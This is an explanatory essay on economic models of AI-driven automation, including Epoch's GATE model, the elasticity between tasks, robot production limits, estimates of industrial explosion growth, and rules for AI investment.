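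If effective compute grew sevenfold a year, AI would become able to do about another 13% of all tasks each year on GATE's slope. By the time workers finished two years of retraining, AI would be able to do another quarter of all tasks, possibly including the one they had trained for. An intermediate setting would have to represent choices about retraining, and Epoch left it for later because the planner would then have to make decisions about workers and AI investment together.

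### What early automation pays

A lower ρ changes how much revenue AI generates before full automation, and therefore how much money is available to fund full automation. The amount of computation that full automation requires stays the same.

GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. With the default ρ and mobile workers, raising that share to 20% increases world output by up to 21%, or about $24 trillion a year. With ρ at −5 and immobile workers, the same step adds at most 1.5%, or $1.7 trillion. Going from 80% to 90% roughly triples output in the first case and adds 9% in the second. The gains come late in both cases, but with a very low ρ almost all of them come only when the last few tasks are automated.

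How much this delays full automation depends on how far ahead investors look. GATE's far-sighted planner may keep buying chips through years of poor returns. Investors limited to current revenue would have much less to spend, which would slow automation and postpone the revenue from later tasks.

Even in the harsh case, if the world saved its usual 27% of the extra $1.7 trillion, it would have about $460 billion a year to invest, more than twice what GATE's economy initially spends on chips. This helps explain why Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent very fast growth in GATE. They had expected Baumol effects to matter more and were surprised that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. But some of the $460 billion would go to things other than AI, and AI companies would have to persuade investors that the larger rewards were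 coming.

### Where the elasticity comes from

Epoch based its default value of ρ on work by Knoblach and colleagues, who in 2019 combined many estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other in the US economy. They put the long-run elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch converted both ends of that range to ρ, which gives −1.22 and −0.15, and took roughly the midpoint.

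That range makes the economic effect of AI very uncertain. With half of tasks automated and workers free to move, output can rise to at most 2.3 times its original level at one end of the range and 32 times at the other. Averaging the two elasticities before converting them to ρ, rather than after, gives a ρ of −0.52 and raises the ceiling from 3.1 to 3.8 times the original output.

A more basic problem is that Knoblach and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, whereas GATE needs the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, a farm uses more of them for work machines already do, and also gives them work people used to do. An estimate for capital and labour includes both responses, but a task model counts the second separately, as automation. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit on the elasticity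 between tasks. If they are right, GATE's default makes tasks too easy to substitute for one another.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 instead. They cite a different survey of the evidence, in which Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 for capital and labour. They also cite more recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. If 0.3 is right for capital and labour, the figure for tasks should be lower still, so they try 0.1 as well. They also try 0.5.

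Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet this share fell from 4.3% of value added in the private business sector around 2000 to about 3.0%. If the elasticity of substitution were above 1, the increase in computing power should have raised the share.

The falling share is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, a tenfold increase in their work relative to total output would have cut their share by 78% with GATE's elasticity and by more than 99% with Jones and Tonetti's. The share fell by only about 30%, probably because people kept finding new uses for computers, which obscured the effect of the elasticity.

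### The weak-link case

Many growth economists, reasoning from history, expect bottlenecks to matter more than they do in GATE. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has been going on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. They explain the stability of capital's share of income by two effects that can offset each other, as machines take on more tasks while the output of those tasks gets cheaper.

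Jones and Tonetti put numbers on the argument. They ask what would happen if part of the economy became infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed:

output multiple = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is that part's share of GDP. This matches the formula for T in GATE when workers stay put, since σ/(1 − σ) equals −1/ρ, but it uses a share of income, which is easier to measure than a share of tasks.

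Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP and calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18% if σ were 0.3. The gain would be 50% at 0.5 and about 87% at GATE's 0.61, and GDP would more than triple at 0.75.

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so displaced lawyers and programmers produce nothing. If cognitive workers are half of the workforce, and all of them move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 rises from 18% to nearly 50%. That is still modest for an economy with unlimited thinking.

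Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation has mattered in the past by holding the set of automated tasks in American business fixed at its 1950 level while letting machines and people improve as they actually did. In this counterfactual, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 is 87% lower. Better machines help little if they can only do the same tasks, because the other tasks soon limit output.

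The result depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These figures imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation were half as high, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points, leaving little evidence for the argument.

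They then simulate the future with their feedback loop between automation and new ideas. In the version based on the whole private business sector, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the version where machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

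A rough formula in the paper shows what separates the two versions:

strength of the feedback loop = (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, g is the initial growth rate of output (3%), and 0.5% is how fast people get better at their tasks. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1. With σ at 0.3, the result is about 1 when x is 1.7%, as in business as a whole, and about 2 when x is 4%, as in the computer industry.

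Putting GATE's elasticity of 0.61 into the formula gives about 1.6 for business as a whole. Automation at its ordinary historical pace would then be enough to make growth explode eventually. Much of Epoch's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about this elasticity, which neither side has measured for tasks.

The elasticity matters just as much if a few tasks can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may continue to do some tasks for decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If AI did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity and could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold with their elasticity. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. With GATE's elasticity, the same formula gives a 100-fold rise in output.

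The paper is a preliminary draft, and other versions contain different figures. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, cites 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, because automation could come sooner than Jones considers. This objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the elasticity, because a weak link holds back output only until someone automates it.

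In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*), Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, he writes in the working-paper version, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

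Jones doesn't rule out a large acceleration, and calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, stresses the delay instead. The transistor comparison supports a delay but can't show how long it will be. Computers did only a limited range of tasks in those decades, and how fast AI will widen that range is uncertain.

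### Work that growth can do without

In GATE and in Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential. Restrepo (2025) drops this assumption in *We Won't be Missed*. He divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs for growth to continue unhindered, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. He assumes that AI can already do all valuable work with enough computing power, and asks what happens as computing power expands.

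The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows in proportion to computing power and labour, and the growth comes from computing power. Wages approach the value of the computing power it would take to do a person's work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if many people still have jobs.

Much of today's work may never be automated, according to Restrepo, because automating it wouldn't be worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) quotes him suggesting that computing power might go to work that is "critical for future progress", such as reducing existential risks. People would keep the other jobs.

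In GATE, the last bottleneck disappears only when AI can do every task. If some tasks are supplementary, the limit on growth could disappear earlier. Suppose the hardest 30% of tasks on GATE's list were all supplementary. AI could then do all the bottleneck work with about two orders of magnitude less effective compute than it would need to do every task. If even one of the hardest tasks were a bottleneck, this difference would disappear. Restrepo gives a reason to ask which tasks are essential, but GATE ranks tasks only by difficulty, so it can't be used to identify them.

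### One elasticity for every pair of tasks

The ceilings above all use the same ρ for every pair of tasks and every stage of automation. In a review published by Epoch AI, Ben Golub called this a significant limitation. He pointed to a 2025 paper by Ide and Talamàs, which emphasises that how people and AI complement each other changes as AI improves. An AI that handles routine work makes an experienced specialist more valuable, but a better AI might supervise the specialist or do the whole job.

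If ρ can change, early data on how people work with AI may be a poor guide to later stages. With half of tasks automated and workers free to move, increasing ρ from −0.65 to −0.3 would raise GATE's ceiling from 3.1 to about 7. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile for this reason, though he didn't recommend letting ρ change in this version of GATE.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell objected to using one elasticity for the whole economy. He said he wouldn't know how to begin estimating the elasticity between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Washing and cutting hair are much closer complements, since a barber has to do one before the other. Fradkin replied that macroeconomists make this simplification all the time, but agreed that it matters a great deal here.

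Their alternative is to let the elasticity differ between industries, or between the tasks within a job. Then it matters which tasks AI automates as well as how many. Suppose each industry needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, GATE's default elasticity applies between industries, and workers can't move. Automating half the tasks in every industry then adds nothing to output, because the other half still limits each industry. Automating every task in half the industries can double output, but GATE predicts the same output in both cases.

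Fradkin expects the largest gains when AI takes over a whole production process and the company no longer has to fit its work around people. This could happen in some industries long before AI can do every task in the economy. Output might then grow in jumps, with disappointing gains in partly automated industries and very large gains in the first industries to be fully automated.

Data from a single industry might not be enough to determine the elasticity. Suppose AI raised the amount of code developers write by 180% but the number of programs they release by only 30%. If coding is half of the work behind a release and the other half hasn't changed, an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's figure, would explain the result. If coding is only a third of the work, GATE's 0.61 would explain it about as well.

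## Physical capital, robots and manual work

GATE's tasks cover the whole economy, including bricklaying and nursing, but its digital workers are only software. In the model, a chip running a capable enough AI replaces a bricklayer as completely as it replaces a translator. Epoch acknowledges in *GATE* that such an AI would probably need robots or other equipment, and that leaving them out leads to some unrealistic results. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of the world's output on AI.

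A more realistic model would rank manual and cognitive tasks separately, because AI has made slower progress with physical work. Each AI worker on a manual task would then need a body as well as computing power:

AI workers on a manual task = the smaller of (robots × workers replaced per robot) and (inference compute / runtime cost per worker)

Like the stock of chips, the stock of robots would grow through production and shrink through wear, and it would have its own price and adjustment cost. The model would also need data from physical work, since training compute alone would no longer determine which manual tasks AI can do. Epoch left all this out partly because nobody has good measurements of what manual tasks are worth or how robot production responds to investment.

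Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the distinction between manual and cognitive work matters less than it seems. He points out that some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that the machinery is good enough if something intelligent controls it. But this doesn't show how much practice an AI would need to learn that control. Developers currently train robots on recordings of people operating them remotely, which take human work to produce.

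### Machines and buildings

Even with perfect robots, workers need things to work with. GATE's full production function is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the labour input from people and digital workers, K is ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, and F is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so F has no effect.

This form assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and ordinary capital is 1. If it were 0.5, with the same weights and no fixed resource, output relative to its starting level would be 1 / (0.35/K + 0.65/T), where K and T are also multiples of their starting levels. The table compares output under the two elasticities when capital doesn't grow.

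| Labour input | Output, GATE's formula | Output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 4.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 20 times | 2.8 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 times |

The evidence favours an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Epoch derived its elasticity between tasks from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour. At those values, ten times as much labour would multiply output by between 2.2 and 4.1. GATE therefore probably overstates how much a sudden increase in digital workers would raise output.

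The difference disappears once capital catches up, because ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the output in either case. How long that takes depends partly on GATE's adjustment cost for ordinary capital:

total spending = I + a × I² / (2K)

I is the value of the new capital at ordinary prices, and the timescale a is one year. Adding 10% to the capital stock in a year costs 1.05 times the ordinary price, and doubling it costs 1.5 times. By contrast, doubling the stock of AI chips in a year costs ten times the ordinary price, so in GATE, factories and offices are much easier to expand than computing power.

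The *GATE* paper greatly overstates this cost. It says that investing an amount equal to the whole stock in one year would waste around 70% of the money, but the formula gives 27%. Epoch may have confused the wasted share with the share that becomes capital, which is about 73%. The timescale is uncertain. One set of estimates that Epoch cites, from British data for 1970 to 2000, ranges from about 1 to 3 years, and another from about 0.1 to 10. At 3 years, doubling the stock in a year would cost 2.5 times the ordinary price. These estimates come from economies where capital grew slowly, so they are weak evidence about the cost of such fast growth.

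If the labour input rose tenfold overnight and the world still saved 27% of its output, GATE's formulas imply that ordinary capital would grow by about 20% in the first year. With an elasticity of 0.5, there would be less output to save, and capital would grow by about 8%. Output would eventually reach the same level, but much later.

### A test of the capital supply

Korinek and colleagues tested how much their scenarios for 2030 depend on the supply of capital. In their model, investors provide more capital when it earns more. By default, the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in the return on capital before depreciation. A study of wealth and automation by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo implies a figure of about 6%, but Korinek and colleagues halved it because much of the evidence points to a weaker response. The table shows how their extreme scenario for 2030 changes when the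 capital stock responds more or less strongly to returns.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in earnings | 1% | 3% (default) | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Return on capital after wear, per year | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The same AI adds twice as much to GDP when capital is plentiful as when it is scarce. In the substantial scenario the gain varies less, from 6.4% to 10%, because less automation requires less new capital. AI does the same share of tasks in every column, so the test measures how scarce capital limits output, but not whether it would also slow AI's progress. The model also has only one kind of capital, so it can't separate the effects of a shortage of robots from those of a shortage of office buildings.

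### How many robots the world could build

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each type the world produced in 2025.

| Type of robot | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
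| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at how fast factories have responded to sudden demand. US production of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

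They then imagined that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though American car makers have converted existing plants in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Parts could be a tighter limit. Every major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The world's whole supply of the two scarcest kinds would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. They conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year,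 and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

A robot that worked around the clock would supply as many hours as 4.4 full-time workers. Building 10 million robots a year would therefore add the equivalent of 44 million workers annually, or 1.2% of the world's labour force. If production reached that rate in 2030 and then doubled every year, robots could match the hours of today's whole labour force by about 2036, ignoring wear and repairs. If it doubled every two years, they would take until about 2040.

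In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd (2025) gives a far higher figure. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, manufacturers could build about 840 million a year. Todd thinks a billion a year might be possible within five years. But 840 million humanoids would need about 5 billion planetary reducers, the type used in load-bearing joints, and the world makes about 3 million a year. An estimate based on weight omits such shortages, so Denain and Rivière's figures seem a better guide to the first few years.

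A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. The speaker compares robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to replace most taxis because of manufacturing and regulation. Much of the disagreement with Denain and Rivière is about when capable robots will first exist. Denain and Rivière assume they will by the end of 2027, while the speaker doesn't think today's humanoids are anywhere near capable enough.

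Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle if robots work well. Full-size humanoids cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most in today's small production runs, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder says the Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for a child-sized model, and that Tesla reportedly hopes to sell Optimus, its adult-sized robot, for $20,000. Todd expects costs to start at about $100,000 and fall below $10,000 with mass production. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced human work worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, or in about four months at $10 an hour, which is closer to the world average.

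### Growth after full automation

Once AI can do every task, GATE's economy is close to an AK economy, in which saving can increase every input. Its growth rate then depends on how much each dollar of capital produces in a year and how fast that capital wears out.

If every job needed a robot, a $30,000 robot would cost about $6,800 per worker replaced, and the chips that control it would add about $3,300, based on Binder's figures for data centres. GATE's production function and starting figures imply that the economy could then double in about 1.5 years, or about 14 years if robots cost $200,000. These estimates assume that people consume nothing, that rapid expansion costs nothing extra, and that robots wear out at 30% a year, as GATE's chips do. Leaving out robots therefore matters a great deal if they stay expensive, but much less if mass production makes them as cheap as small cars.

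Land and other fixed resources slow this growth as the economy expands. If labour and ordinary capital both grow tenfold, output does too when μ is 0, but it grows only 7.9-fold when μ is 0.1 and fivefold when μ is 0.3, the top of Epoch's range. The return on new capital falls until all output goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. The expansion before that point would still be large. If capital initially produces three times as much as it takes to maintain it, the stock grows about 39-fold before growth stops with μ at 0.3, and about 59,000-fold with μ at 0.1.

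GATE has only one kind of output, which the planner can turn into chips, machines or meals. *The AI Industrial Explosion* instead uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. For every good, production has to cover three uses:

production = amount used up in making other goods + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the largest growth rate, g, that all sectors can sustain together if people consume nothing. The table shows how long a fully automated economy with no new technology would take to double in size as Binder adds obstacles one at a time.

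| Obstacles included | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining costs double and energy costs rise | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

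With every obstacle included and factories running as they do now, physical output grows by 26% a year. If robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the doubling time in the second row rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also arrived at a doubling time of about a year in *The Industrial Explosion*, a report for Forethought.

The table describes an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so the first doubling would take longer. Binder calculates that electricity generation, one of the slowest sectors to expand, would double in about four years, then double again in another two.

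### Objections to yearly doubling

Binder's calculation assumes that natural resources get more expensive to extract, rather than treating them as fixed. Mining is such a small part of the economy that doubling or tripling the cost of copper slows growth only slightly. Oil is a bigger problem, because quadrupling the economy's capital with current methods would use up most of the remaining oil. With factories running day and night, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this allows for only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed that four hours is too little and that batteries can be expensive, so the doubling time would probably be longer than 1.5 years.

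Another commenter thought it very plausible that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, since the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but hadn't investigated them in detail and admitted that the tables might hide a bottleneck within a larger sector. Denain and Rivière's reducers, for example, account for very little of the machinery sector's output but could limit humanoid production for several years.

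A third reader asked who would buy so many goods, and others suggested that arms races could absorb any amount of production. Binder also argues that countries and companies would reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals, and calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

Binder also considers a case in which people still have to do one task in 20. Displaced workers could all move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise in the same case, because it assumes displaced workers stay idle. Binder's figure is an upper limit, since it assumes everyone can do the remaining work.

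The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion is possible but revealed very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence that an automated economy could reproduce its own capital quickly, but they can't show whether AI will learn every manual task or whether governments will allow AI to do those tasks.

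One comment on *The Industrial Explosion* proposed biological robots as a faster route than ordinary factories. Fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days, so engineered organisms might multiply quickly and then change into larger robots. Nobody has built such organisms, whereas Binder's estimate relies only on existing production methods once AI and robots can do the work.

### Which limits delay full automation

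GATE's date for full automation depends on how far AI training has progressed, not on whether the equipment to use AI widely exists. A shortage of chips, or of electricity to run them, delays that date directly. A shortage of land or ordinary factories delays it only by making the economy poorer, which leaves less to invest in AI. That effect is probably small once automation is well advanced. In the example with ten times as much labour and an elasticity of 0.5, the world would still save about $72 trillion a year, over 300 times the initial spending on chips in GATE.

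Limits on robots could delay both full automation and its effect on output. If AI lacks data from physical work, or if no robot hand is dexterous enough, AI can't do some manual tasks at any price, and full automation isn't possible yet. Once a few robots can do every manual task, building more only increases how much work AI does. At the production rates above, people could still be doing most manual work several years after full automation.

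Slow robot production could also slow improvements to the robots themselves, because developers need data from robots at work. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, research still depends on physical tasks after AI has taken over much of the thinking. If better chips require experiments that only people can carry out, a lack of laboratory robots could also delay full automation.

Davidson's takeoff model counts only cognitive tasks, so its date for 100% automation doesn't depend on robots learning manual work. GATE's date covers both cognitive and manual tasks, but the model leaves out the extra equipment and data that manual work needs, so the date is probably too early.

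## How the models decide what is invested in AI

GATE's planner picks the best spending plan for all future years at once, while Davidson's takeoff model raises spending according to a rule. Even with identical technology, first-year spending under the two approaches can differ by a factor of more than 100.

### The planner's problem

GATE's planner tries to make this total as large as possible:

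welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − n) × t) × [c^(1 − η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt

c is consumption per person t years from now, and the term containing c converts it into well-being. The integral adds this up over all future years. The discount rate β of 5% makes each year count for less than the one before. Population growth n, at 0.25% a year, offsets a little of this because later years have more people.

With η at 1.45, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people get. Doubling today's consumption for a year adds as much well-being as 0.6 years' worth of today's consumption would if each extra dollar added as much well-being as it does now. At ten times today's consumption the gain is 1.4 years' worth, and it approaches only 2.2 as consumption grows without limit.

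At every moment, consumption plus the planner's investments in chips, research and ordinary capital can't exceed the economy's output, because the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

The planner buys extra chips at the start of the simulation because they make all the later growth happen sooner. Starting early also spreads the expansion over more years, which saves money because chips cost far more when the stock grows quickly. An investor who looked only at current earnings would buy few extra chips this early, because AI training has to grow by 2.4 orders of magnitude before AI can do any new tasks.

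### $25 trillion in the first year

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, the best plan is to invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product. The *GATE* paper gives the share as 20%. The $25 trillion is 125 times the $200 billion a year that Epoch uses as the starting level of spending on chips, and 50 times the announced budget of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Replacing worn-out capital already takes nearly all of the world's saving, so the planner has to cut consumption sharply or let other capital run down.

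Most of the money goes on the extra cost of expanding quickly. Under GATE's formula, spending the whole $25 trillion on chips would initially buy only about four times as many as $200 billion does, at an average of 460 times the ordinary price.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the result to the value of human work. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year (GATE's production function implies about $70 trillion), and AI would take over much of that after full automation. Even a very large investment can therefore pay off if it brings full automation sooner.

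Suppose full automation would arrive in ten years and immediately make everyone ten times as rich, with no growth before then. Under GATE's welfare formula, getting it a year earlier would be worth about $70 trillion today. Cutting this year's consumption by $25 trillion does as much harm as losing $33 trillion in small amounts, because each further cut hurts more. The cut is therefore worthwhile even if it brings full automation forward by only about six months.

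Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why nobody is investing $25 trillion. AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits they create. Investors may doubt that AI can automate everything, or may not know the cost of automating physical work. They may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. They may also be conformist or too attached to what is normal. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason, and they concede that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take GATE's result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

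That evidence seems weak because the planner knows how much computation full automation takes and that it will work without robots, while real investors know neither. The planner can also always get more chips by paying more, but in 2025 real investors could not have bought $25 trillion of chips at any price.

### Discouraging the planner

Epoch AI added two options to GATE that make the planner more cautious. The research wedge, ξ, represents the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. With a wedge of 10, the planner expects each research dollar to achieve only what ten cents would:

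expected growth of S = θ × (R / ξ)^λ × S^(−φ)

Research actually remains as productive as before, so chips and algorithms improve faster than the planner expected. According to the *GATE* paper, the planner never learns from this and keeps to the original plan.

Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, probably in part because λ is low. At λ = 0.14, dividing the research budget by 10 lowers expected progress by only 28%, and it would take a wedge of about 14 million to make research look a tenth as productive. (The paper's equation for the return on an extra research dollar omits a division by ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look more rewarding.) The wedge also doesn't apply to spending on chips, although companies that buy chips may also capture only part of the resulting AI's value to the world.

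In the second option, the planner is unsure how far automation can go. The planner assigns a probability to each of several possible curves from computing power to automation. All follow the true curve at first, but every curve except one goes flat before AI can do all tasks. The planner chooses the spending with the best expected result. When AI passes the level at which a curve would have gone flat, the planner rejects that curve and makes a new plan.

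Potlogea and Ho modeled a planner who sees a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches 100%. The planner cannot learn which is true until AI passes 30%, which takes 3.7 of the 8.3 orders of magnitude to full automation. After that, the planner is certain that automation will reach 100%. Real investors revise their views with every new AI system, and some would remain doubtful long after 30%.

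Together, the wedge and the uncertainty reduce initial AI investment from 24% of gross world product to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. This cut would hardly slow the build-out at first. If all the money went on chips, the planner would buy only about 12% fewer of them, because the last few trillion dollars mostly cover the extra cost of building quickly.

### Spending by rule

In Davidson's takeoff model, AI spending speeds up once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, with no planner choosing the amount. In Davidson's central estimate, factories then limit the growth of chip production to about 25% a year (a continuous rate of 22%). If spending grew at the same rate from $200 billion, it would take about 22 years to reach $25 trillion.

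The planner would spend more if full automation became more valuable, but under Davidson's rule investment would grow at the same rate after the wake-up, so the rule is less useful for studying taxes or changes in expected profits. But it doesn't require anyone to foresee the date of full automation, and readers can compare its growth rates with those of past industrial expansions.

A reinvestment rule can also depend directly on what AI earns. Suppose AI companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on computing power, and revenue depends on effective compute C:

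revenue = constant × C^ε

If revenue doubles whenever effective compute quadruples, ε is 0.5. Better chips and algorithms also raise the effective compute that a dollar buys, at a rate h. When growth is steady, effective compute grows as fast as spending and efficiency combined:

growth of C = ε × (growth of C) + h

Solving for the growth of C gives

growth of C = h / (1 − ε)

Based on Epoch's estimates for early 2025, h is about 80% a year, continuously compounded. Chips contribute 27.5 percentage points of this, and software, which doubles in efficiency every 16 months, contributes 52. With ε at 0.5, effective compute grows at 160% a year on the same basis, which is a fivefold increase each year. Half of that rate comes from better technology and half from higher spending. The table starts with spending of $200 billion a year and holds h constant.

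| ε | Effective compute, growth per year | Spending, growth per year | Years until spending reaches $25 trillion | Orders of magnitude of compute gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2-fold | None | Never | – |
| 0.3 | 3.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 14 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 14-fold | 6.5-fold | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 3,000-fold | 1,300-fold | 0.7 | 2.3 |

As ε nears 1, each increase in computing power earns almost enough to pay for another increase of the same size, and the growth rate in the formula rises without limit. At exactly 1, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating as long as technology improves. Above 1, computing power would become infinite in a finite time. Factories couldn't come close to delivering the growth in the bottom row, so chip supply would limit growth long before it reached that rate.

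The planner spends heavily from the start to make AI profitable, while spending under the rule stays lower until that has happened. When ε is 0.5, spending under the rule takes six years to reach the planner's starting level, and by then effective compute has covered half the distance to full automation. When ε is 0.3, it has covered most of the distance.

GATE's defaults suggest a value of ε for a rule that ties AI spending to world output instead of AI revenue. Each order of magnitude of effective compute automates about 15% of tasks. If AI labour is plentiful, displaced workers can move and ordinary capital stays fixed, output is proportional to (1 − f)^−1.65, where f is the share of tasks automated. Together these give approximately

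ε = 0.11 / (1 − f)

This is 0.12 when AI can do 10% of tasks, 0.22 at 50% and 0.55 at 80%, and it passes 1 at 89%. Even at 50%, effective compute grows only 2.8-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold if spending didn't grow at all. Under such a rule, higher output would speed up AI only slightly until most tasks were automated, and enormously after that.

### What competition changes

In the review published by Epoch AI, Golub points out that a planner can stand in for a market if people can trade everything that matters, including risks and future goods. Competition then leads to the planner's solution, except where research has effects that nobody pays for. Golub suggests adding investment wedges to GATE, meaning taxes, subsidies or anything else that makes an investment more or less attractive to a company than to the planner. He thinks they would be easy to include and could have large effects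 on the date of full automation.

Some wedges would increase investment. If one company may end up with most of the AI market, each company has a reason to spend heavily now for a better chance at the monopoly profits. Golub also questioned whether companies do too little AI research, because they ignore both the risks and the benefits that research creates for others. Epoch's research wedge can represent too little research but not too much.

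Competition could also increase the demand for AI. When a company replaces workers with AI, it keeps all the savings, but other companies bear most of the loss when those workers buy less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show that companies can therefore automate more than is good even for their owners, although they all foresee the result. More competition can make the problem worse. They propose a tax on automation that would make each company pay for the consumer demand lost when it replaces workers.

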